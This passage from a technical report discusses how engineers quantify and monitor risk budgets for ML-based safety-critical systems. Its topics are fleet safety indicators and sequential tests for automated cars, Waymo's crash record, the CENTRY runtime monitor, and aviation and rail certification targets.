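Words can mislead as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that "fair chance" meant different things to different people when the United States was planning the Bay of Pigs invasion. They see numbers mainly as a way to compare arguments and explore "what if" questions.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which concerns the most capable general-purpose AI models, reports on interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had a positive view of quantitative methods. That person had used Bayesian networks and found that experts could provide useful estimates. For overall confidence to reach 95%, each probability in the paper's safety argument would have to be about 99.3%, which few people can tell from 98% by judgement.

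### Using numbers where data supports them

A sensible compromise is to calculate with the quantities that engineers can measure and to describe the remaining doubts in words. Engineers can estimate the camera's miss rate from test results, and the accuracy of the labels by comparing them with a second group's labels. They have no comparable data on whether the list of hazards is complete, so a figure such as "97% complete" would be little more than a guess.

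Engineers can sometimes include a doubt in the statistical bound. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) lets assessors state how confident they are that test results are independent, and finds the lowest confidence in the bound that is consistent with their beliefs. Ignoring doubt about independence can make the result extremely optimistic. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* derives similar results for the combined probability of missed and false detections, including when assessors do not know which kind of error occurred.

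Engineers can calculate how much a doubt would matter if it were correct, even when they cannot assign it a probability. For example, if the labellers may have overlooked half of the misses, engineers can double the measured miss rate and check whether the car would still meet its limit.

The same approach shows where extra work would help most. Suppose the main argument supports a failure probability of 2.5×10⁻⁷, half the blocked-lane limit of 5×10⁻⁷, and a backup argument guarantees that the probability is at most 10⁻³ even if the main argument is wrong. To stay within the limit overall, the team would need about 99.975% confidence in the main argument, which no assessor could credibly claim. If the car also had a separate emergency brake that prevented 99% of the remaining failures, the backup bound would fall to 10⁻⁵, and 97.5% confidence would be enough. The team would still have to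 show that the brake works in the cases where the main argument is wrong.

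## Tracking the risk budget once the system is in use

Before a car goes on sale, its safety case depends on estimates, such as that it will encounter a partly blocked lane once in 50 hours of driving. Once customers use the car, the manufacturer can compare these estimates with what happens on the road. Werling and colleagues consider this comparison essential because developers may have overlooked a hazard scenario, and real conditions may differ from their assumptions or change later.

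Suppose a fleet of 10,000 cars each use the automated system for 400 hours a year. Together they drive 4 million hours a year, or about 11,000 a day. Suppose also that the manufacturer's risk budget is 10⁻⁶ injuries per hour, or one per million hours. This is a round number close to the rate for human drivers in the BMW example, 9×10⁻⁷ injuries of any severity per hour.

### What to count

The budget limits injuries, but injuries are too rare to steer by. If a faulty update raised the injury rate to five times the budget, about five people would get hurt over three months before the count looked clearly wrong. Engineers therefore also count events that happen more often:

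| Event | What a change may mean | How the count can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries | The car does more harm than planned | The warning comes late |
| Collisions | The same, but sooner | Light contacts may leave no record |
| Near misses | Dangerous situations have become more common | Their relation to injuries may change |
| Fallbacks, such as a stop in the lane | The car meets more conditions it can't handle | A broken monitor also reduces the number of fallbacks |
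| Disagreements between sensors | One sensor has got worse | Sensors that miss the same object do not disagree |
| Broken assumptions | An estimate in the safety case is wrong | Nobody checks assumptions that nobody wrote down |

A frequent event is a useful warning only if engineers know how it relates to harm. Suppose the fleet's history contains 500 near misses and 5 injuries, or one injury per 100 near misses. The budget then corresponds to 100 near misses per million hours, and engineers would notice a doubling within a month or so. But five injuries are too few to estimate the ratio precisely, and its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 2.3 injuries per 100 near misses. An update can also change the ratio. If it eliminates only the mild near misses, the count falls but just as many people get hurt.

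A broken assumption is often the earliest warning that a system may exceed its risk budget. The blocked-lane limit of one failure in two million encounters is based on one encounter every 50 hours. Engineers would therefore expect 200 encounters in 10,000 hours, which the fleet drives in about a day. If they counted 400, the car would be using up that part of its budget twice as fast as planned, even though it had not yet hit anybody.

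### Safety performance indicators

UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) is the third edition of UL 4600, a safety standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. The standard requires developers to link such counts to the safety case through safety performance indicators (SPIs). *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity and a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false.

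A camera's miss rate of 1% is not a safety performance indicator (SPI) on its own, because whether 1% is good enough depends on the car's other sensors. The miss rate becomes an SPI when engineers attach it to a claim, such as "the camera misses at most 3 vehicles in 1,000", and set the threshold at 3 per 1,000. The smoothness of the ride through a bend is usually a measure of comfort, not an SPI. UL 4600 sets no acceptable level of risk or pass mark, so developers have to derive the thresholds from their own risk budget.

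*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) reviews UL 4600's clauses on SPIs. Lagging indicators, such as collisions, record past harm or failures. Leading indicators, such as unexpected fallbacks, are meant to predict them. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone. It also strongly recommends that developers compare what the leading indicators predicted with what later happened, and correct the predictions. In the near-miss example, developers would recalculate the ratio of one in 100 after every new injury.

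A single injury does not disprove a claim about a rate. If the budget allows one incident of some type per 100 million kilometres, engineers need the whole fleet's history to tell whether an incident is the one they allowed for or part of a trend. Exceeding the threshold for one hazard also does not necessarily put the car over its total risk budget. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that acceptability under UL 4600 depends on the overall risk, and that the standard highly recommends adding up the individual risks.

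The reverse mistake is to assume that a claim is true because its indicator looks good. An indicator may catch only some of the ways a claim can fail, and a large safety case has many claims with no indicator at all. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose indicators for the indicators, which they call meta-SPIs. One detects collisions that happened even though no lower-level indicator had crossed its threshold. Such a collision deserves investigation even if the injury count is well within the budget, because it shows the early warnings did not work. The proposal is preliminary, and they do not report results from a real fleet.

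### Comparing the record with the budget

After three months, the fleet has driven 1 million hours without an injury. The 95% upper bound on the injury rate is 3.0×10⁻⁶ per hour, three times the budget. Six months later, the total is one injury in 3 million hours, and the upper bound has fallen to about 1.6×10⁻⁶ per hour. Both bounds are above the budget, so neither record shows that the car meets it.

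Nor does either result show that the car exceeds the budget. One injury in 3 million hours gives a 95% lower bound of only 1.7×10⁻⁸ per hour, so the true rate could be far below the budget. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true rate exceeds the budget fell from 37% after the first million hours to 20% after 3 million, despite the injury.

A planned test at 95% confidence would need these results to settle the question:

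| Hours driven | Injuries that show the budget is met | Injuries that show the budget is exceeded |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Not possible | 4 or more |
| 3 million | 0 | 7 or more |
| 10 million | 4 or fewer | 16 or more |
| 30 million | 20 or fewer | 40 or more |

The range between the two columns is wide at first. After 10 million hours, which takes this fleet two and a half years, any number from 5 to 15 is inconclusive. The result will be inconclusive most of the time, so a manufacturer needs to decide in advance what it will do in that case.

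### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

The table is valid for a single test whose date is fixed in advance. A manufacturer that monitors a fleet checks the data constantly, and every check is another chance of a false alarm. Suppose the fleet runs for 1 million hours each quarter, the true injury rate is exactly at the budget, and engineers raise an alarm after any quarter with four or more injuries. The chance of a false alarm is 1.9% in any one quarter, but the chance of at least one over three years is 21%. If the engineers apply the same rule to 50 separate indicators, they can expect about one false alarm every quarter.

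Repeating an ordinary 5% test on the running total doesn't solve the problem, because a fleet that is exactly at its budget will eventually trigger an alarm. Repeated testing also makes it easier to pass by luck, just as extending a failed test drive does.

A sequential test allows for this from the start. Engineers choose a rate that would worry them, say three times the budget, and calculate how much better it explains the record than the budget itself does. For k injuries in T million hours, the score is:

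score = 3ᵏ × e⁻²ᵀ

The score starts at 1. Each injury triples it, and each million hours without an injury divides it by about 7.4. If the true rate is at or below the budget, the score's expected value never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often the engineers check it. They can therefore check it every morning and raise an alarm when it reaches 20.

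In exchange, they need somewhat stronger evidence. The alarm requires 5 injuries instead of 4 in the first million hours, 9 instead of 7 in 3 million, and 21 instead of 16 in 10 million. This score is also poor at detecting small excesses. When the injury rate is one and a half times the budget, the score tends to fall, so the alarm will probably never sound. Engineers can average the scores for several worrying rates, which keeps the guarantee and makes the test sensitive to both large and small excesses.

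The same method can show that the car meets its budget. If engineers compare the budget with a rate a quarter as high, they need 4.0 million hours without an injury, or 5.8 million with one. A single planned test would need 3.0 million or 4.7 million hours, respectively. By running this comparison for every possible rate, they get an upper bound on the injury rate that they can validly quote at any time.

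### A robot that decides when it has looked enough

Korchi and Waga (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Sequential Verification for Sensing-Efficient Robot Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, applied a sequential test to individual movements of a simulated robot. The robot crosses an unfamiliar map of small squares. Its sensor is noisy, so before each step it must decide whether the squares ahead are empty or need another scan.

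The robot keeps a running score for each square and treats the square as empty only when the evidence is strong enough. Korchi and Waga allow a 5% chance per mission that the robot mistakes any occupied square for an empty one, and divide this error budget equally among the squares. On a map of 512 by 512 squares, the allowed chance of error for each square is about 2 in 10 million. This limit holds however many scans the robot takes, so it can stop scanning as soon as a square passes the test.

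In 324 test missions, the robot reached its goal every time without a collision and took 123 scans on average. A robot that always took four scans at each position did equally well but averaged 224. In a comparison where both robots used the same route-planning settings, the first robot took 71% fewer scans than the second with the least sensor noise and 14% fewer with the most.

Korchi and Waga warn that the error budget is an upper limit under their model of the sensor, not an estimate of how often the robot collides. In a separate set of 108 missions, for example, they varied the error budget from 1% to 10% and saw no collisions. Similarly, for a fleet, a 5% chance of a false alarm does not measure how many people the cars will injure.

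The guarantee also depends on each scan having its own random error. When Korchi and Waga gave the sensor a persistent bias for each square, the robot completed none of 54 missions, almost always stopping because it could not gather enough evidence. The robot with four fixed scans completed 30 of these missions and collided in 7. Stopping was the safer failure here, but this was largely luck, since the guarantee no longer applied.

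### CENTRY: separate budgets and hidden states

A sequential test can show that something has got worse, but not what. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, propose a monitor that also tries to identify the cause. It divides an AI system's risk budget among the training and reference data, the hardware, and the models or algorithms. "Hardware" here means the computing resources available to the system, not parts such as brakes.

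Nobody can observe the risk from each part directly, so CENTRY treats the three risks as hidden states that change slowly. A fourth, fast-changing state accounts for the ordinary ups and downs of the system's behaviour. The monitor sees only what goes into the system and what comes out, and repeats a cycle:

1. It predicts the system's next interaction with its environment.
2. It calculates how surprising the actual interaction is.
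3. It updates its estimates of the hidden states and turns each of the three risks into a rating between 0 and 1.
4. It compares the ratings with their thresholds, chooses an intervention if necessary, and updates its own model.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. The assistant normally cites a source or recommends a review, but this time it confidently replies that two medicines need no special monitoring. CENTRY had assigned such a reply a probability of 4%, so its surprise is −ln(0.04) = 3.2, above the 2.5 threshold for closer inspection. The rating for data risk is 0.977, while the other two ratings are below 0.04.

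CENTRY changes nothing if the rating is 0.3 or less. Between 0.3 and 0.9, it switches off an unreliable reference source. Above 0.9, it also requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give a confident answer. The rating here is above 0.9, so CENTRY takes this strictest option and predicts that the rating will drop to 0.02. For the other parts of the budget, it could limit computing time, switch to a safer model or require a person's approval.

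All these numbers are assumptions. Banerjee and Raju have not tested CENTRY in an experiment, so the predicted improvement is not evidence that the intervention works. They prove many theorems about it, but under demanding conditions. One theorem guarantees that all three risks stay within budget for a given number of steps with, say, 95% probability. Over 100 steps, if the three risks share the remaining 5% equally, the estimated probability of exceeding any one budget at any one step must be at most 0.017%. The estimates have to be accurate at that level, and checking this would take many thousands of cases with known outcomes.

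Banerjee and Raju add up the three risks and compare the sum with the total budget, but they point out that spare budget in one part can then hide an excess in another. Suppose the budgets for data, hardware and models are 5, 1 and 4 injuries per 10 million hours, and the actual risks are 8, 0.5 and 1. The total of 9.5 is within the limit of 10, although the data risk is 60% over its budget. CENTRY therefore also requires each part to stay within its own budget.

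The ratings are harder to use than this example suggests. In the medical example, 0.977 is the probability that a hidden quantity is above zero, so engineers can't subtract it from a budget of injuries per hour. Surprise doesn't measure risk either, because a harmful answer that the assistant gives every day registers as no surprise. CENTRY's main contribution at this stage is to link a suspected cause to a specific, reversible response, and a fleet operator could adopt that link with much simpler statistics.

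### Late and missing reports

Every calculation so far assumes that the manufacturer knows about all the injuries. But a sore neck from a minor crash may become an insurance claim long after the drive, so recent months look safer than earlier ones. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar delay in fraud detection, credit scoring and clinical risk assessment, where the correct answer may arrive days, weeks or months after the decision.

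A simple remedy is to count only hours that are old enough for the reports to have arrived. If the fleet has driven 3 million hours with one injury, but reports for the last million are still incomplete, the estimate uses one injury in 2 million hours. This raises the upper bound on the injury rate from 1.6×10⁻⁶ to 2.4×10⁻⁶ per hour.

In the meantime, engineers can check whether the inputs have changed, but this is a poor substitute because many changes do no harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* cites research showing that existing methods raise false alarms over harmless changes. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) instead tests whether the model's average loss has risen by more than an acceptable amount. According to Banerjee and Raju, the method combines a few true labels with many synthetic ones and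 limits false alarms however long the monitoring lasts. A carmaker could use it by having people label a small random sample of each day's recordings.

Some injuries are never reported. If the manufacturer hears about only half of them, the upper bound after 1 million hours without a report is 6.0×10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the original figure. A fleet with twice the permitted injury rate would appear to be exactly on budget, and a sequential test would probably not raise an alarm for years. More driving does not correct this error, just as more scans did not help the robot with a biased sensor.

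Engineers can use an independent source to estimate the share of injuries that go unreported. Suppose police records list 20 injuries involving the fleet, and the manufacturer knew about 15 of them. The manufacturer is then missing about a quarter of such injuries, with a 95% upper bound of 46%. The police records are probably incomplete too, and the injuries missing from both sources may be of a different kind, such as those of a cyclist who falls while avoiding the car and rides home. Under-reporting that affects one group more than others is especially worrying if the manufacturer has set a separate limit for each group.

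### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, a new detector runs on real sensor data before it controls anything. Herd and colleagues call its outputs "safe probes" because a mistake has no effect on the car. The fleet could expose a new detector to 10,000 hours of varied traffic in a day, in the weather and on the roads that customers encounter.

Comparing the old and new detectors still requires correct labels. Many teams would start by labelling the cases where the detectors disagree, because these are easy to find automatically. Suppose each detector misses 10 vehicles in 1,000, and six of these are the same. Between them they miss 14 vehicles, but they disagree on only eight. Checking the disagreements won't reveal the other six, which the new detector still misses. A random sample of ordinary recordings, labelled with the help of another sensor, would reveal some of them.

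Shadow operation also can't show what the new software would have caused, because the recording shows only what followed from the actions the car actually took. If the new software had braked two seconds earlier, the driver behind might have reacted badly, or the blocked lane might never have become dangerous. The method therefore suits detectors, whose outputs engineers can check against the scene, better than software that plans the car's movements. For a planner, engineers need to simulate the drive from the point where the two versions' decisions differ, and the simulation relies on assumptions about other drivers.

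Herd and colleagues suggest how to act on the results for each situation. If there is plenty of evidence that the detector performs below the required level, the developers should improve the model. If it seems good enough but there is little evidence, they should collect more data from that situation before relying on the detector there. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector's recall was both poor and uncertain, so it is sensible to exclude that condition first and collect the data afterwards.

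### How much evidence survives an update

After a software update, developers need to know which version their evidence describes. Ratiu and colleagues note that UL 4600 requires developers to link SPI data to the configuration it came from, and to consider whether an update calls for new SPIs. Without this link, a manufacturer might count millions of hours of driving with an old detector as evidence for a new one.

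Suppose the old version drove 3 million hours without an injury and the new one has driven 500,000. If all the old hours count, the upper bound on the injury rate is 8.6×10⁻⁷ per hour, and the car appears to meet its budget. If none count, the bound is 6.0×10⁻⁶. If half count, it is 1.5×10⁻⁶. The choice of how many old hours to count affects the bound more than the new version's own record does, and there is no general rule for making it.

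It is easier to justify an answer for each part of the risk calculation than for the total:

- Data on how badly people get hurt at a given impact speed remains valid, because the update does not change human bodies.
- The number of blocked lanes per hour remains valid unless the update changes where, when or how the car drives.
- Brake tests remain valid if the brakes and their control software are the same.
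- A retrained detector needs a new miss rate, but engineers can run it on old recordings if the sensors have not changed.
- Counts of fallbacks start again if the update changes the threshold for a fallback.

Building up the risk from components has another advantage when a new version is released. Most of the inputs to the simulation remain usable, while the whole-car record loses much of its value. Engineers still need to do some driving with the new version, because an update can change how the parts work together. The calculation by Zhao and colleagues, described earlier, shows how quickly the necessary distance grows when confidence in the new version falls.

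Frequent updates also make the alarms less reliable. If a company releases a version every month and starts a new test with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it has up to a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. It can also miss a slow decline, because no single version drives long enough to trigger an alarm. The company would do better to run a test for each version and one continuous test for the whole fleet, and to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm between them.

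### Closing roads, reverting versions and pausing the fleet

BMW's monitoring starts with the controlled stops that its car makes when it can no longer continue safely. In Werling and colleagues' example, a dedicated team analyses all such stops across the fleet around the clock. If an unexpected cluster appears in a region or on a section of road, BMW must immediately shut the system down there under criteria set in advance. Werling and colleagues report that the fleet is performing within expected norms, but they publish neither the criteria nor the counts.

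Closing a road is one of several possible responses. Ratiu and colleagues mention lower speeds, a smaller operating area and, in extreme cases, grounding the fleet. A manufacturer could write its rules down like this:

| Finding | Response | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of unexplained stops on one road | Close that road to the system | Engineers find the cause and test the remedy there |
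| Poor results in one condition, such as drizzle | Exclude the condition or drive more slowly in it | New tests in that condition meet its limit |
| A new version does worse than the old one | Go back to the old version | A corrected version passes the same comparison |
| The injury rate exceeds the budget, or a serious failure has no known cause | Pause the fleet | Engineers fix the cause and the revised risk estimate is within the budget |
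| The bound is above the budget, with no sign of excess | Collect more data and do not add cars or roads | The upper bound falls below the budget |

The strength of evidence needed should depend on how disruptive the response is. Suppose the fleet uses 2,000 road sections and each normally sees one controlled stop every two weeks. If the team closes any section with four or more stops in a week, it will close three or four sections every week by chance alone. Raising the limit to six stops reduces this to about one section in eight months. The lower limit may still be better, because drivers on a closed section only have to drive themselves, while waiting for two more stops could leave a real hazard in place. A decision to pause 10,000 cars needs stronger evidence, because that many false alarms would be unacceptable.

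A team can revert to an old version on evidence that the new one is worse, even without evidence that it exceeds the budget. Suppose the old version had one injury in 3 million hours and the new one has three in its first million. Three injuries are not enough to show that the new version exceeds the budget. But if both versions were equally safe, the chance of at least three of the four injuries occurring in the new version's hours would be only about 5%. That is a good reason to revert if the old version still works, unless the update fixed a serious fault. The comparison is fair only if both versions drove on similar roads in similar weather, and a team that repeats it every day needs a sequential test.

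How quickly the manufacturer has to act depends on the size of the fleet. If the injury rate rises to ten times the budget, a fleet of 10,000 cars will injure someone about every nine days, and a fleet of 100 about every two and a half years. Banerjee and Raju divide the time to bring a risk under control into the time to notice it and the time for the response to work, so a company can see where it is losing days. Being able to close a road by remote command within minutes is of little use if the company takes a month to analyze the reports.

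Pausing a fleet doesn't remove all risk, because people then drive the same journeys themselves. If a safety factor of 2 sets the budget at half the human injury rate, a fleet that exceeds the budget by 50% still injures fewer people than human drivers would, so a pause would mean more injuries. But the manufacturer has broken the promise its approval was based on, and it may not know whether the excess will grow. If engineers can tell which situation causes the excess, restricting the fleet in that situation is usually better than pausing it. If they can't, a pause is easier to defend, because the next failure may be worse than those on record.

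Deciding when to lift a restriction is harder than deciding to impose one. If the team closed a road after a chance cluster of stops, that road would have had fewer stops the next week anyway, so an apparent improvement does not show that a repair worked. A closed road also produces no new evidence about the system. The team can collect some through shadow operation, in which customers drive the road themselves while the detector runs in the background.

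## What road transport, aviation, rail and medicine require in practice

A carmaker can write its own rules for restricting or pausing a fleet, but regulators influence what it must show before the fleet starts operating and what it must report afterwards. Their requirements differ greatly between sectors, even when the machine-learning components are similar.

| Sector | Numerical target | Who sets it | How developers show uncertainty | What they monitor after release |
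|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roads (UN and EU) | No binding figure; an indicative 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour in one EU regulation | The manufacturer, subject to review by an authority | In the safety documentation, with no fixed confidence level | Crashes and other safety incidents |
| Aviation | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each catastrophic failure condition | The regulator | Probabilities for hardware, assurance levels for software, performance bounds for learned components | Safety incidents, and data recorded for the learned component |
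| Rail (EU) | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ per operating hour for certain technical failures | EU law | Probabilities for hardware, integrity levels for software | Accidents and incidents |
| Medicine (US) | No general figure | The manufacturer, subject to review by the regulator | Confidence intervals, overall and for groups of patients | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions; often also the model's performance |

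### Approving an automated car

UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane, such as the traffic-jam system in the BMW example. Nolte and colleagues point out that it accepts some remaining risk, because it concentrates on collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For some situations it defines "preventable" with a formula. If a slower car cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the automated car must avoid a collision whenever:

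time to collision > difference in speed ÷ (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

The first term is the time margin needed to brake at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a delay before braking. If the automated car is travelling at 60 km/h and the other car enters its lane at 20 km/h, the limit is 1.28 seconds, or a gap of about 14 metres. The manufacturer does not have to prevent every collision at a shorter gap.

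The approval authority examines the manufacturer's safety documentation and has the car tested on a track and on public roads. One track test uses an obstacle only partly in the lane, much like the blocked lane in the BMW example. Except in an emergency, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond to a takeover request before it starts its controlled stop. It must also record events such as takeover requests.

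A few track runs can't confirm a limit of one failure in two million encounters, so the authority has to judge that claim from the manufacturer's documents. The quality of the safety case therefore matters more than the track runs.

Under the EU's Regulation 2022/1426 on fully automated vehicles, the manufacturer sets the acceptance criteria, but a footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving cars, trucks, buses and coaches. That figure is ten times the human rate in BMW's simplified example. The manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the risk is not unreasonable compared with similar transport services. Once the vehicles are in use, it must report serious safety incidents and send the authorities regular reports.

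The new UN rules for fully automated driving are not yet in force. The UN forum adopted them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Countries in the agreement have six months to object under a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it will take effect at the end of January 2027, except in countries that have objected or chosen to apply it later.

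A parallel proposal would create a global technical regulation with similar content. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers would have to provide a safety management system, a safety case, tests in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitoring after release. These requirements cover most of the methods described in earlier sections, but manufacturers would still have to choose and justify the numbers.

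### How a robotaxi company decides to release its software

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of applying for type approval, so a company's internal criteria carry more weight. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published twelve acceptance criteria for deciding whether its driving system is ready and described who makes the decision (Waymo, 2025). It applies the same analysis when it changes the system or expands its service.

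According to a statement reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025), Waymo's deployment criteria cover the system's stated requirements, its performance where it will operate, known risks, and monitoring for new ones. Waymo combines numerical results with expert judgement because it believes no single measure can establish safety. That is sensible, since a low predicted crash rate would give little assurance if the company could not detect new hazards. Because the decision depends partly on judgement, outsiders cannot reproduce it from the crash statistics alone.

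A crash rate below that of human drivers in Waymo's public record is evidence that its earlier release decisions were sound, but the company does not use that rate to define what is safe enough to release.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

Figures released by Waymo (2026) on 24 September show that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with those of all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding motorways. It adjusts the human rate to reflect the parts of each city where its own cars drive most.

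The crash counts in the table are approximations calculated from the published rates and percentages. The intervals reflect only random variation in Waymo's crashes, with the human rate treated as exactly known.

| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
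| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84% to 97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction in injury crashes is far too large to be due to chance. The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes is less certain because it is based on about three crashes. Waymo takes crash severity from police reports and lists it as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If two serious crashes were missing from the count for this reason, the reduction would be about 91%.

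Minor crashes need separate treatment because companies have had to report contacts that a human driver would not report to the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported crashes with other vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed no vehicle's speed by more than 1 mph. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the road-safety institute IIHS read descriptions of 736 crashes involving driverless and supervised test vehicles from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person might have reported only 22% of them to the police.

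The 81% reduction in injury crashes mentioned earlier comes from this study and has a 95% interval of 68% to 89%. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that people might have reported, at 0.32 times the human rate (interval 0.25 to 0.40).

The total combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle only 0.09 times as often as human drivers did. They were hit from behind 0.60 times as often, but the interval extended to 1.03, so the result is compatible with no improvement. Only three of the 64 crashes involved cyclists, at a ratio of 1.19. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.38 to 3.69, which is compatible with a large reduction or a large increase. The newer Waymo data are much more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes against 65 expected.

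The two comparisons use different human baselines. Waymo puts the human rate at 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.49. Waymo gives more weight to busy districts and raises the human figure to account for the 32% of injury crashes not reported to the police. Teoh and colleagues use whole urban areas and make no such adjustment, but they leave out Waymo crashes that seemed too minor to report. Because the methods differ, their similar results are stronger evidence together than either result alone.

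Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in about 222 billion miles, or about six per 271 million miles. Any fatal Waymo crashes are among its three most serious, but the company does not report how many of those were fatal. If all three were, there would still be a 15% chance of seeing three or fewer at the human rate. If none were, the chance of seeing zero would be about 1 in 400. The comparison is rough because the years and the mix of cities differ. Waymo says it has too few miles to test for a difference in deaths.

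These figures also do not show that Waymo meets the stricter European standard of a competent and careful driver. Nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover, so Waymo cannot calculate their crash rate from public data. It does compare its cars with an attentive, unimpaired driver in simulated conflicts.

Empty cars also lower the injury rate, because they have no occupants to injure. In 31 of the 64 crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed, nobody was in the Waymo vehicle. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, since airbag deployments fell by about as much as injuries did.

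Waymo's crash data are also hard to use when a regulator has to approve the next software version. Waymo combines the miles driven with all its past versions, because separating them would leave too few crashes to estimate a rate for each. If a recent version were somewhat worse, the combined rate would barely change.

### Aviation's target of one in a billion

The target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour comes from dividing a risk budget. Regulators started from historical records in which serious accidents happened about once per million flight hours. About a tenth of these resulted from failures of aircraft systems, or one in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potential failure conditions that could be catastrophic, and divided the rate equally:

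10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The target therefore applies to one failure condition, such as losing all pitch control, and isn't an error rate for a piece of software. Less severe conditions have looser targets, such as 10⁻⁷ for those classed as hazardous. Regulators also prohibit designs in which any single failure, however unlikely, could cause a catastrophe.

Levy and Perl present aviation as a model for AI regulation because its numerical targets are explicit. They write that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under DO-178. But that record depends on specifications that engineers can check line by line. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the flight-control software largely followed its designers' specification, which was itself dangerous. With a learned component, training data serves as much of the specification, which makes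 this kind of mistake harder to find.

Testing alone could not show that a learned component meets the target, because 95% confidence would require 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or 1,000 aircraft flying continuously for more than 340 years. Designers therefore have to divide the requirement among several parts. If a learned runway detector gives a dangerous output once in 10,000 hours, and an independent monitor misses one such output in 100,000, the combined rate is 10⁻⁹ per hour. Each part is then testable, but the engineers have to show that the monitor does not fail in the same conditions as the detector.

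The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued detailed guidance on machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper keeps the existing safety targets and adds "learning assurance", a set of objectives for data, training and testing. One objective is for applicants to provide generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a model may perform on new data than on the data its developers used.

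Such bounds are much coarser than the target. For a finished model and a million independent test images, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.0012 per image, rather than per flight hour, at 95% confidence. EASA therefore said in its paper that it would at first exclude learned components from the two highest assurance levels, which engineers normally assign to software whose failure could have catastrophic or hazardous effects.

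EASA also expects applicants to decide which data the aircraft must record so that they can keep checking safety in service. In November 2025 it published a formal proposal, NPA 2025-07, to turn its work on trustworthy AI into detailed specifications.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) brought together specialists from aircraft, railway and car companies. It covers only models that finish learning before they enter service, and lists probabilistic assessment as the first of seven main challenges. If a model stops changing, its test results can still apply in service, but a model that kept learning in flight would become a new, untested component after every update.

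### Driverless trains on open tracks

Driverless metros have run for decades without learned obstacle detection, because fences, tunnels and platform doors keep people and objects off the track. A regional railway has level crossings, open stations and fallen trees, so a driverless train there needs a way to detect obstacles.

EU rules on railway risk assessment set numerical targets for technical systems when a company explicitly estimates risk. A failure that could lead directly to an accident with many deaths may occur at most once in 10⁹ operating hours. If the accident would typically affect only a few people and kill at least one, the limit is once in 10⁷ hours. Engineers apply these figures to functions of the system and, as in aviation, control software mistakes through a disciplined development process.

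The choice between the two targets affects how reliable an obstacle detector must be and how much testing it needs. Suppose a person is on the track ahead of a train once in 10,000 hours and every missed detection is fatal. To stay within 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the detector may miss at most one person in 1,000, which engineers could demonstrate with about 3,000 independent trials and no misses. If a truck blocks a crossing once in 10,000 hours and a collision could kill many passengers, the limit of 10⁻⁹ allows one miss in 100,000 and requires about 300,000 trials. These encounter rates are invented, and a real line would need its own.

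Braking distance limits what even a perfect detector can achieve. A train travelling at 120 km/h that brakes at 0.9 m/s² needs about 620 metres to stop. If someone steps onto the track 200 metres ahead, neither a human driver nor a computer can stop the train in time. A fair comparison with human drivers must therefore count only obstacles that were visible early enough to make a difference.

The German research project safe.trAIn, led by Siemens Mobility, worked on a safety case for a driverless regional train with learned obstacle detection. Its researchers developed a method that starts from known weaknesses of machine learning, such as inaccurate labels or poor robustness. For each weakness relevant to the train, the team derives a checkable requirement, then collects measurements or takes countermeasures until it can argue that the weakness is under control.

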